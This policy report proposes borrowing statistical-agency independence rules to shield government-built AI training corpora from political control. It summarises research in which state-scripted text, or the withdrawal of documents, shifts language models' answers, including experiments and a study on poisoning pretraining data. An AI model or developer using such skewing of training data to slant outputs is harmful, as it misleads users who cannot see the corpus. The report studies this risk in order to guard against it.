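# How the rules of official statistics could protect government-built AI training data from political control

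## Government-built training data and how statistical agencies work

A training corpus is the text or other data from which an AI model learns. Companies assemble most of the large ones, but several governments now build their own, both to supply universities and small firms that cannot gather enough data themselves and to get more of the national language and culture into the models people use. A corpus whose contents a government body selects, labels or approves is a state-curated corpus, and the public body that builds and maintains it is a corpus office. Officials in that office can influence what models output about the government they work for. Official statistics haveـlong posed a similar problem, because governments pay for the unemployment and inflation figures by which voters judge them. Many governments have adopted rules that limit ministers' influence over those figures, and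 these rules may suggest ways to protect a corpus.

Suppose that a national corpus holds 50,000 documents of similar length about mine safety: 30,000 inspectors' reports, 15,000 press releases from the mining ministry and 5,000 other items. The ministry then withdraws the inspectors' reports, citing confidentiality, which is an ordinary administrative act. The press releases' share of the material rises from 30 to 75 percent, although nobody has added propaganda or edited a model. The next developers to download the corpus train on that mixture. If someone later asks one of their models whether the mines are safe, the answer may rely heavily on the ministry's account, and the developers would find nothing in their own records to explain why.

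### How a corpus shapes a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining comes first: the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step the training software computes an error, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. It then nudges the model's internal numbers so that the average error falls. If documents of kind k supply a share wₖ of all the tokens, and Lₖ is the average error on documents of that kind, the quantity the software works to reduce is

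L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

When an official deletes one kind of document, with share w, its term drops out of the sum and every other share is multiplied by 1/(1 − w). Within the subject of mine safety, w was 0.6, so the other shares are multiplied by 2.5, and a share of 30 percent becomes 75 percent.

Developers usually mix a national corpus with text from the web and other sources. The inspectors' reports might reach the model through those sources, in which case the shift in shares would be smaller than in the mining example. Finding out how much a shift of a given size changes a model's answers would take experiments, not just arithmetic.

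Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers, refuses and behaves. It takes far less data than pretraining and uses examples such as questions paired with good answers. *The Data Crunch* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation paper urging the US government to open its data to AI developers, treats data as critical to both stages. South Korea's science ministry has already paid for both kinds of data. In August 2026 it announced the release of 29 datasets, totaling 1.56 trillion tokens, that five company teams had built with public money (Financial News, *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free*, 2026). Upstage contributed a trillion tokens for pretraining and 500,000 records for post-training. SK Telecom included about 10,000 "red teaming" records, which developers use to test a model's safety. These records reflect Korean law and "the common values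 of Korean society", so although they are a tiny part of the release, somebody had to decide what those values are.

In this report, a model's values are the stable preferences and judgments it shows across many answers. If a model gives the wrong number of mining deaths, that is a factual error, and anyone with the right number can point it out. But a model that treats strikes as a nuisance in a thousand conversations about mines, railways and schools is showing a value, even though none of its answers may contain a false statement.

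Political capture occurs when office-holders control a public body's output and use it to serve their own interests against the body's stated purpose. The conflict with that purpose distinguishes capture from policy. A government that openly decides to put more minority-language text into its corpus is making policy, and voters can argue with it. The mining ministry in the example is engaged in capture, because the corpus exists to provide models with information about the country and the ministry is using it to protect itself.

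### Who builds the corpora, and who chooses the contents

China's programme is by far the largest of the four described here. The National Data Administration (NDA), the central agency for data policy, counted more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" in June 2025, according to Hoffman's *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (2026). The official figure was about 120,000 by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), and in August Gulf Daily News (2026) reported a newer official figure of more than 126,000. On 3 June 2026 the NDA issued a plan for datasets in 19 sectors, including agriculture, healthcare, public security and social credit, and five further "innovation areas" such as autonomous driving.

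Many organisations supply these datasets, and the central authorities set the terms, including technical standards under which a "correct" viewpoint is a mark of quality. A research institute under the NDA's guidance runs a National Dataset Management Service Platform, where suppliers publish datasets, users search for them and officials monitor their construction. The platform has been on trial since April 2026 and had released 1,350 datasets from 516 certified organisations by 31 May, according to the Digital China Summit (2026). That is about one percent of the national total, so for now the central authorities probably shape the datasets' contents more through plans and standards than through the platform.

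Hoffman also describes the oversight that the June plan requires, which covers collection, cleaning, labelling, quality inspection and audit. A statistician would recognise most of these steps but would find no separation between the people who oversee the datasets and the people whose policy the datasets serve. Without that separation, good records make political control easier.

Taiwan's programme is smaller and much nearer to the mining example, because it consists of text. In its description of the *Taiwan AI Training Corpus*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reports working with more than 200 agencies, including the Ministry of Culture and the Council of Indigenous Peoples, to collect good Traditional Chinese writing on subjects such as history, local culture and education. The ministry has also written a standard licence so that agencies can release text without copyright disputes. Agencies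 choose what to hand over, and the ministry chooses what to look for. A deputy minister, Lin Yi-jing, told reporters that the government's digital policy should help developers build models reflecting Taiwan's "cultural and political perspectives", the Taipei Times reported. That is a legitimate aim for a small democracy, since models learn its language mostly from text written elsewhere. But it also makes capture harder to identify, because a minister who favours one political perspective can claim to be pursuing that aim.

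The British scheme is broader and vaguer. *National Data Library* (2026), a UK government progress update from January of that year, describes a plan to improve access to public-sector data for services and research as well as for AI, with over £100 million in funding. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs the library. In September 2025, the department set up an advisory group with members from industry, universities and civil society, co-chaired by one of the department's own directors. According to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* page, members serve 12-month terms, subject to review, and the group "does not hold decision-making authority". Members can therefore object to a decision about the library's contents but cannot stop it.

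South Korea's government began by funding AI training datasets one project at a time, and its science ministry did not start a government-wide census of AI training data until April 2026 (Lee, 2026, *South Korea begins nationwide AI data census to unlock public datasets*). The ministry and its National Information Society Agency (NIA) run the main outlet, the website AI Hub, which offered 945 state-funded datasets at the end of 2025. An amendment to the AI Basic Act, which cleared the Cabinet on 13 October 2026 and takes effect in April 2027, will require publicly funded projects to give their training data to AI Hub. Those running a project may withhold data if they judge that sharing it would expose trade secrets or personal information, infringe copyright or endanger national security (Kim Mi-jeong, 2026, *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과*). The executive will set further grounds for withholding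 data by presidential decree.

In South Korea, project teams decide what goes into the data more than any central editor does. For the August release, each company planned its own data, and the NIA and a telecommunications standards body then checked it for quality, personal information and harmful content. Approving data afterwards gives the state less control than selecting it would, though a determined government could stretch the definition of "harmful".

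### Text and tables

The dataset counts are a poor guide to political risk because most datasets contain no opinions. Rainfall figures, for example, express no attitude towards the government, although a gauge can be faulty and a government might even falsify its readings. But a model that learns to predict text such as speeches, school textbooks or court judgments also learns any attitudes the text expresses, including praise and blame.

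Most of the data governments hold is not text. Chuang Ming-fen, a department head at Taiwan's digital ministry, told the Taipei Times that only about 1,000 of the 50,000 datasets the government had released contained full text, and that developers needed text more than the compiled statistics it usually offers. South Korea's AI Hub has both kinds, and the OECD's entry for *AI Hub* (2026) mentions Korean-language data alongside healthcare, video and image data. The draft of the Chinese plan, the National Data Administration's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), emphasizes data for systems that act in the physical world, such as robots. Many of China's 126,000 datasets may be of this kind, with little bearing on politics.

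The British library includes both sorts. One of its five pilot projects looks at wider use of weather and climate data from the Met Office, the national weather service. Another would prepare legal texts from the National Archives so that AI systems can advise small firms on the law. If someone dropped a category of judgments from the legal collection, the advice could favour one side in a dispute, and a café owner asking about a lease would have no way to know.

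The distinction between text and tables is not sharp. Someone has to label the photographs in an image dataset, and could label the same man with a placard "protester" or "rioter". Tables require similar choices about categories, such as who counts as unemployed, but statisticians have worked on those choices for generations, which makes statistical agencies a useful comparison.

### What a statistical agency does, and why governments keep their distance

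A statistical agency is a government body whose main work is producing official statistics. Its staff run censuses and surveys, draw on administrative records such as tax files, and publish figures on population, prices, employment and other subjects. The ministry or department in which an agency sits is called its parent agency. South Korea's statistical agency, which coordinates 1,306 sets of national statistics, began in 1948 as a bureau of the Government Information Agency and moved to the Economic Planning Board in 1961, according to a history it published when it was renamed the Ministry of Data and Statistics (2025). The choice of parent matters because it can place the people who measure the economy inside the body that plans it, as it did in South Korea for decades.

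A government may be tempted to manipulate a price index, and it can do so without falsifying any prices. Statisticians take a basket of goods, weight each by its share of household spending, and average the price changes. If rents have a weight of 20 percent and rise by 10 percent while everything else rises by 2 percent, inflation is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. Without rents in the basket, it is 2 percent. A minister facing an election would prefer the lower number, and so would a treasury that raises pensions in line with inflation.

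Many governments have responded by giving their agencies professional independence, which is the authority to decide methods, content and timing without political approval. Politicians give up some control because a figure people distrust is of little use even when it is correct. Lenders who distrust an inflation rate may charge higher interest, and unions and employers cannot use it to settle a wage claim. Ministers also need sound figures to govern. This independence is narrow, since the government still funds the agency and can decide that the country needs a new survey, but it has no say in the results.

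The arrangement also does not keep politics out of official statistics, and even audits of those statistics can be misused for political ends. In August 2026 South Korea's auditor general apologised for abuses of audit powers, including coercive questioning, in audits of official statistics under the former president Yoon Suk Yeol (Financial News, *Auditor General apologizes for Yoon administration's statistics and West Sea audit*, 2026).

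A government-built training corpus resembles a price index in many ways. The public pays for both, and the people in charge of the money have an interest in the result. The price index and the training error are both weighted averages, so leaving out one component raises the influence of the rest. The Korean ministry plans to change the items and weights of its index in the second half of 2026 to follow changes in what people buy, as Herald Business reported in *Push to enact National Data Framework Act*. A corpus office that reviewed its mixture of documents would be doing similar work.

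Nobody outside a statistical agency can rerun a census, and similarly, few developers could rebuild a national corpus to check whether the official one is fair. South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection examined the country's training data in 2026 and found that the science ministry had spent more than 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on 908 datasets between 2017 and 2024. MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026) reports that a set of 1,000 dental images from the privacy regulator overlapped in training subject with part of a ministry dataset, and that some public datasets were hard or impossible to use because of faulty annotations and mismatched files. A developer would soon notice a mismatched file, but nothing in the download would show that officials had removed a document.

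Yoon-Seok Ko, a vice president of the NIA, says in GovInsider's *The AI government playbook, according to South Korea's govtech agency NIA* that new administrations let their predecessors' work on data lapse because data is "invisible and hard to experience directly". They keep the data centres, which people can see and use every day. Ko is worried about neglect, but the same invisibility would also make political interference harder to notice.

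One large difference between a price index and a training corpus is how their weights can be set. Statisticians can work out how heavily rents should count in a price index by surveying households about their spending. No survey could establish what share of a corpus should be inspectors' reports, because a corpus has no true value to approximate, as a price index does.

### Training data and statistical law

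Of the four countries, South Korea has come closest to giving a statistical agency authority over every kind of data, so it is the best place to see how the idea works in practice. It has not, however, put a training corpus under its statistics law.

Until 2025, South Korea kept official statistics separate from other data policy. ESCAP's *Republic of Korea data governance profile* describes a system in which the interior ministry oversaw public data, the science ministry promoted the data industry, and the statistics office, then under the finance ministry, operated under the Statistics Act. In October 2025 the office became the Ministry of Data and Statistics and moved under the prime minister. Its head, Ahn Hyung-jun, was the first to come from the agency's own staff since its foundation in 1990, which supporters of professional independence would welcome. But the ministry presented the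 move under the prime minister as a gain in power, saying his authority would help it coordinate data policy across the government.

A National Data Framework bill would supply the legal basis. Cho Seung-rae, a member of parliament, introduced a version on 27 May 2026 that was still pending in July. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's summary in *정부, 2026년 하반기 경제성장전략 발표* (2026), the head of the statistics ministry would designate certain holdings as "national data", run a platform for them and draw up a plan every three years. A National Data Committee inside the ministry would coordinate policy, and data on defence, diplomacy and national security would normally be excluded. This is the closest proposal in the Korean debate to statistical control of training data, but it falls some way short of it, because the bill would create a new law separate from the Statistics Act, with powers to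 designate and connect data. Ahn said in December 2025 that existing data laws would apply first and the new one would cover the rest, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing a Basic Law Above Individual Ministry Data Regulations*. If that design holds, AI Hub will stay with the science ministry under the AI Basic Act.

Most of the statistics ministry's own work on AI concerns its figures. It wants AI systems to get official numbers from the source instead of second-hand, as Jun (2026) describes in *Data ministry explores AI-friendly global data standards with OECD, ADB*. Kim Gi-rang (2026), in *데이터처, 'AI 국가 데이터망' 만든다…물가·기사 검증도 자동화*, reports a plan that goes further, turning every ministry's policy documents into databases from which AI can learn. These documents are text, and ministries use them to justify their own decisions. A statistical agency that assembled them would be acting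 as a corpus office, even if the law did not call it one.

The Chinese, Taiwanese and British programmes all sit outside their countries' statistical agencies. A proposal to move such a programme into one may exist, but it is not among the recommendations of *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on the subject by international experts. The paper gives governments eight principles for sharing data with AI developers, including transparency, privacy and public benefit, but not independence from ministers. Its accountability principle concerns the AI systems that developers build with the data. The experts wanted governments to share more data and to do so responsibly. Their four case studies include the British health service's transfer of 1.6 million patients' records to the company DeepMind, which caused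 a public backlash, and a farming project in Colombia that they praise for using non-personal data. Their summary of what keeps governments from sharing data mentions technology, the internal culture of public bodies, public attitudes and who pays, but not ministers withholding documents because they are embarrassing.

In *데이터 정책 거버넌스의 과제*, a column on the Korean reforms, Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeop (2026) argues that a statistical agency has a weak claim to steer data policy as a whole. In Lee's view, statistics aim at finished figures that people can trust, with as few errors as possible, whereas data policy aims at openness and at combining and reworking material into something new. The objection has force against the bill, and it is stronger for a corpus than for data in general, because a corpus has no true value to check against. But it is an objection to putting one agency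 in charge of the whole field. A separate corpus office could leave the statisticians where they are and still borrow their rules about who may interfere with the work.

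## Whether government text in the training data changes what a model says

The rules of official statistics are worth borrowing only if control over a corpus gives a government some influence over the models trained on it. The closest evidence comes from studies of news rather than national corpora. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) reports six studies of state-coordinated media. This is news text that a government scripts or selects, regardless of who publishes it. Five of the studies concern China, where the researchers could trace such text to its origin, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

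### State text in ordinary web data

The researchers began by looking for Chinese state text in CulturaX, a public training corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in many languages. Its makers filtered it from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. The researchers already had two collections of state text to compare it with: about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to government scripts, and almost 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They measured how many five-word sequences a web document shared with a state document, using a score called cosine similarity:

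similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are lists of how often each five-word sequence occurs in the two documents. The score is 0 if they share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. A copied article can score this low because web pages surround it with advertisements and other clutter. Two research assistants read sample pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

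About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long runs of wording with state text. These matches were concentrated in documents about politics. Among documents that named particular leaders and institutions, between 3.28 and 23.98 percent matched, depending on the name, while documents about football and the weather stayed close to the average.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Official wording had spread to many other kinds of pages, so a developer who blocked the addresses of state outlets would still have kept most of these documents.

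Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers had to test for state text indirectly. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state text and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages, gave several models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. A model is unlikely to produce ten particular words by chance, so the phrases they completed were probably in their training data.

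The team later repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and posted the results as *Memorization Evidence* on a companion website. The newer models completed more of the phrases, perhaps partly because the team told only them to continue the text without comment. But they also completed state phrases more often than ordinary web phrases, which the change in instructions cannot easily explain.

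### Training a model on scripted news

Because a model can reproduce a slogan without giving slanted answers, Waight and colleagues trained a model themselves to test whether state text changes the answers. They started with Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone can download) that had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on Chinese documents, briefly post-trained it in English, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. They then used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of the base model, which had the same post-training but no training on the added documents.

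The researchers ran this experiment with three different sets of documents:

- **Scripted:** newspaper articles that the government had written.
- **Unscripted:** other articles from China's state-controlled press, paired with the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
- **Random text:** Chinese web pages of similar length, excluding any that resembled state text.

Training on the scripted articles alone would have shown little, because Chinese text may well describe China more kindly than English text does, whoever writes it. A model that had seen almost no Chinese might therefore become more favourable to China after training on any of it. Training on the random pages measures the size of that effect, and training on the unscripted articles also controls for subject, period and newspaper style. If the scripted articles still shift the answers further, the scripting itself is the most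 likely cause.

Scripted news shifted the model's answers further than unscripted articles or random pages did. After 6,400 training examples, the model trained on scripted news gave a more favourable answer than the base model almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The unscripted articles and the random pages also raised the figure above 50, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the base model and the model trained on random pages said it was. The model trained on unscripted news denied it and described a hybrid system, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

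The comparison is good but imperfect, because the researchers paired articles by topics as broad as "local politics", and the scripted articles may have covered more flattering events. The unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers, and the random pages came from a censored web, so the differences between the three sets measure only the effect of scripting. The whole effect of state control on Chinese text could be larger.

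In another respect, the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It used 6,400 examples of up to 512 tokens each, which is at most 3.3 million tokens, or roughly 1/300,000 of what Upstage contributed to South Korea's August release. So little text had such an effect partly because it came last, and models tend to retain more of what they are trained on late. The same articles scattered through a full pretraining run would surely have less effect. The 80 percent figure also measures only how often the answers were more favourable, so a slightly kinder answer counts as much as a glowing one.

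The researchers got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect weakened but persisted when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. It also spread to other languages, especially those whose writing shares tokens with the simplified characters of mainland China. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. This gives some support to Taiwan's reasons for building its own corpus, since it suggests that mainland state text can affect a model's answers to readers in Taiwan.

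### How commercial models answer in different languages

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the state text, so Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. A model draws more on Chinese text when a user writes in Chinese. If Chinese state text affects the answers, the Chinese ones should be more favorable to the Chinese government.

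They put questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which prompt had produced which answer, chose the more favourable one. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for questions about other countries, which is close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

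The researchers then ran the test on more models, with AI models as judges. The larger model in each family showed the larger gap on China, at 84.0 percent for GPT-4o against 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus against 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet. The pattern was the same for real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a wider sample of political requests from the ChatGPT collection, half asked for help writing text such as school essays and work documents, so some of the model's slant may reach readers who never used a chatbot.

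The team collected these answers in 2023 and 2024, so the models were old by the time the paper came out. For *Model Audit*, another page on the companion website, the team put 828 questions to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. For all nine, answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English. The team excluded questions that a model refused to answer, which were more than a fifth of the total for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

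The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro also show that comparing a model's answers across languages can understate its slant. Its Chinese answers were more favourable to China than its English answers only 59 percent of the time, because the English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* compared nine models within each language and ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both. A model with the same slant in every language would show no gap between them.

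A gap between languages can also have innocent causes. People may write more warmly about their own country without any government direction, and the random web pages in the training experiment did make Llama 2 more favourable to China. The final study therefore tested whether the gap is wider where the press is less free. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions and compared the results with the press freedom index of Reporters Without Borders, a campaign group for journalists.

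The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its own language were compared with those in English. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed hardly any difference, and the two GPT models tended to be slightly harsher in the local language. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it does not come from some languages producing warmer answers whatever the subject. *Cross-National Audit*, which covers nine newer models, reports the same relationship.

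This is still a correlation. Countries with unfree media differ from the rest in many ways, and citizens' fear of criticising their rulers would have a similar effect on online text even without scripted news. Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is conclusive alone, but argue that state control of the media explains all their results better than any alternative. Their argument is convincing for China, because the training experiment shows a causal effect, but only suggestive for the other 37 countries.

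### Which state media remain on the open web

In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues released a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, 2026). They extracted the articles from two public training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, using the web addresses of outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of media outlets. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

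Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 percent of English state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Over the same period, state media shrank from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages. Controlled outlets therefore rose modestly, from 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all pages, while editorially independent state outlets fell from 0.22 to about 0.01 percent.

Li and colleagues trace the change to two episodes. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold because publishers had begun to block the crawlers that collect web pages, while controlled outlets mostly stayed. As with the withdrawal of the mine inspectors' reports, one side's share rose in 2024 mainly because the other side left, which required no planning.

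Chatbots that search the web while answering face a similar imbalance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that these chatbots often direct users to state media because it is free to read, while many prominent Western outlets charge readers and most block AI companies' crawlers.

The 93 percent figure depends partly on how outlets are labeled. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so even a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent, so most of the trend remains. Voice of America and China's Xinhua now have the same label, which doesn't indicate which way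 an article leans or whether it is accurate.

State media make up a far larger share of the available text in some smaller languages. The last column of this table is the product of the two figures that Li and colleagues report.

| Language | State media, % of all pages | Controlled outlets, % of state media pages | Controlled outlets, % of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
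| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |

State media can make up a high share of a language's training data because the language has few other publishers, as with Māori and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. Their broadcasters are independent and benefit the languages, so a high share is not in itself a sign of propaganda. But a government that controlled such a broadcaster would have considerable influence over what models learn in that language.

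Li and colleagues found that state media supply only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages, well below the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The figures probably differ because Li's team identified state text by web address and Waight's team identified it by wording. Only 12 percent of the matches Waight's team found came from government or news sites, so counting by address would have given them about 0.2 percent too. The close agreement is partly luck, since the teams used different corpora and lists of outlets, but it suggests that counting addresses can miss most of the state's text.

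Li and colleagues also tested how state media affect a model's answers through retrieval, without any training. In retrieval, software finds documents relevant to a question and gives the model both. The team asked four models who owned each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in the languages of the rival claimants. The answers differed most between languages when the models were given English-language articles from the state media of the country whose language the question was in. The answers became more consistent when the models were given articles from all the claimants together.

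State media also made the answers less accurate in 8 of 16 set-ups and more accurate in 2, while Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in 7 of 8. But the team took its correct answers from Wikipedia, which gives those articles an advantage. The experiment also used older models, GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better. It still matters for a corpus office because developers can use a national corpus for retrieval as well as for training. In retrieval, a document that officials removed would stop informing answers as soon as the developer updated the collection.

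### Favourable answers and model values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers about a particular government, whereas a model's values would show across many subjects. A model could learn to call China a democracy without changing how it treats strikes, protest and the press in any other country. This slant would still be a problem, but a user who avoided the topic would never encounter it.

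In the training experiment, Waight and colleagues also asked the same models about five other countries, and the added Chinese text affected those answers much less. If scripted news had taught Llama 2 a general respect for authority, its answers about the German and British governments should have become more favourable too. The commercial models did answer somewhat more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, but friendly coverage of those two countries in Chinese media could explain that without any change in the models' broader values.

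Other research suggests wider effects. In a review of earlier work, Li and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues in which political biases in pretraining data affected how models detected hate speech and misinformation, tasks that do not ask for a political opinion. They also describe a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which a small amount of ideologically slanted post-training data shifted a model's positions on topics the data did not cover.

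Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, come closer to measuring values directly. They asked models whether they agreed with 239 political statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions and 30 times per version, so that a position counted as strong only if the model held to it under rewording. They grouped the results into eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, and scored the training documents on the same issues:

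stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. If 60 documents support a larger welfare state and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2.

The models' stances closely followed those of their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models already showed this link before post-training. Ceron and colleagues warn that they have shown only a correlation, not that the data produced the views. Causation is especially hard to establish here because the pretraining corpora they studied have such similar stances (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The correlation between models and data is also based on only eight issues.

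They found that documents with a political leaning made up about 5.4 percent of the pretraining data and 2.5 percent of the post-training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one in pretraining and by between four and six to one in post-training, so post-training data can evidently reinforce a slant as well as correct it.

There is good evidence that government text changes a model's answers about that government, and much weaker evidence that it changes the model's values. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one model on the mining ministry's press releases and another on the inspectors' reports, then asking both about safety in mines and on railways. If only the answers about mines differed, the effect would be confined to the topic of the training text.

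### Whether a state-curated corpus would have more effect or less

None of these studies examined a national corpus. They deal with news, most of which developers pick up by accident from the open web. A corpus office would instead supply court judgments, textbooks and ministry reports, with a licence and an official label. Waight's team went beyond news once, in a study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, and concluded that other institutions' text can influence models too. This suggests that the effect is not limited to propaganda.

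The training experiments also added text, whereas officials who want to protect themselves may find it easier to withhold it. Independent outlets have in fact disappeared from the English web, but Li and colleagues did not train models on web data from before and after the disappearance. The effect of losing one side's documents on a model's answers has not yet been measured.

There are several reasons to expect a state-curated corpus to have more effect than state media on the web. Developers may trust it. Web text passes through filters that discard much of it, while a developer might use official text whole and count it several times over. If a corpus supplies a share s of the tokens and the developer counts each of its documents m times, its share becomes

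ms / (1 − s + ms)

If a corpus supplies 1 percent of the training text and is counted five times, its share rises to 4.8 percent. But if it supplies 30 percent of the text about mine safety, the same weighting raises its share of that subject to 68 percent. Developers also often finish pretraining with a short stage on text they consider especially good. OLMo 3, one of the models Ceron and colleagues studied, was trained this way. An official label could get a national corpus into that stage, where, as with the scripted news, it would come late in training and probably have more influence.

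Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of one kind of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country. Government prose is very consistent, and governments build national corpora because their languages are scarce in training data.

National corpora may have a smaller effect, because most will be a tiny part of the text a large developer uses. On subjects that newspapers, researchers and foreign writers cover well, the training data will also include many accounts besides the official one. Much of the material in a national corpus has no political slant. Developers also know where the corpus came from, so they can reduce its weight or leave it out, which is much harder with state wording scattered across millions of unlabelled pages. This protects against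 slanted text in the corpus but not against gaps in it.

Post-training may also undo much of the effect of pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the larger models tested, less than 15 percent of a slant introduced in pretraining remained after ordinary instruction tuning. This is the best reason to doubt that a corpus office could do much harm. But the commercial models that Waight and colleagues audited had all been through extensive post-training, and their answers still differed by language.

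A state-curated corpus would probably have little effect on a large model's answers about subjects that many people write about. It could have a considerable effect where the government is the main source and the language has few speakers, as with mine inspections in a country of five million people. Post-training is also less of a safeguard if the government supplies that data too, as South Korea's science ministry has begun to do through the companies it funds. Officials would need to change far fewer records in post-training data than in a pretraining corpus to alter the balance of the data.

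## How official data have been manipulated, and how it was discovered

Governments have interfered with official data at almost every stage, from the raw figures to the date of publication. The best-known cases include proven manipulation, accusations without evidence, and the punishment of people whose figures were accurate. How each case came to light matters as much as what officials did, because discovery often depended on something a training corpus may lack, such as a true value that outsiders could measure themselves.

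### Method and staff: Argentina's price index

Annual inflation in Argentina passed 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls did not bring it down. In January 2007 the government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people who produced the consumer price index, according to Cavallo's *Online and official price indexes* (2013). Official inflation stayed below 9.7 percent that year, while surveys of expected inflation reached 30 percent.

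Newspapers soon reported that the government had pushed out the index's director, Graciela Bevacqua. La Voz's *Arranca el juicio a Guillermo Moreno y a tres funcionarias* recounts that a lawyer for a civil association used those reports to file a criminal complaint about Guillermo Moreno, the secretary for domestic trade, who had allegedly ordered Bevacqua to reveal data to him. Perfil's *Casación rechazó un recurso de la Fiscalía y un tribunal oral revisará* (2026) dates the complaint to February 2007, so the interference became public within weeks. The prosecutors' case outline, *Indice del alegato fiscal Causa 5197 Manipulacion de datos del Indec* (Ministerio Público Fiscal, 2024), covers the harassment and resignations of Bevacqua and a colleague, Clyde Charré de Trabucchi.

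These departures were a strong sign of trouble at INDEC, but no one could tell from them whether the published inflation rate was false, or by how much. Private economists began tracking small baskets of goods and found much higher inflation. The government replied that their samples were too small to be representative.

Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered that objection with far more data. Between October 2007 and March 2011, his software visited supermarket websites every day and recorded the price of everything on sale, about 20,000 products per retailer. For each category of goods, such as milk, he calculated the average price change from one day to the next:

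R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here rᵢ is product i's price today divided by its price yesterday, and n is the number of products. If the price of one of two products rises by 21 percent and the other stays the same, R is √(1.21 × 1) = 1.1, a rise of 10 percent. Multiplying the daily values of R together gives a price index for the category. Cavallo then averaged the categories using the weights from Argentina's official index, so the government could not blame any gap between the two indexes on a disagreement about what households buy.

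Online prices might still have behaved differently from prices in shops, so Cavallo made similar calculations for four other Latin American countries. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00 percent online and 3.19 percent in the official figures. In Venezuela, the rates were 27.43 and 29.38 percent. The averages for Brazil and Colombia also matched closely. In Argentina, however, online inflation averaged 20.14 percent and official inflation 8.38 percent.

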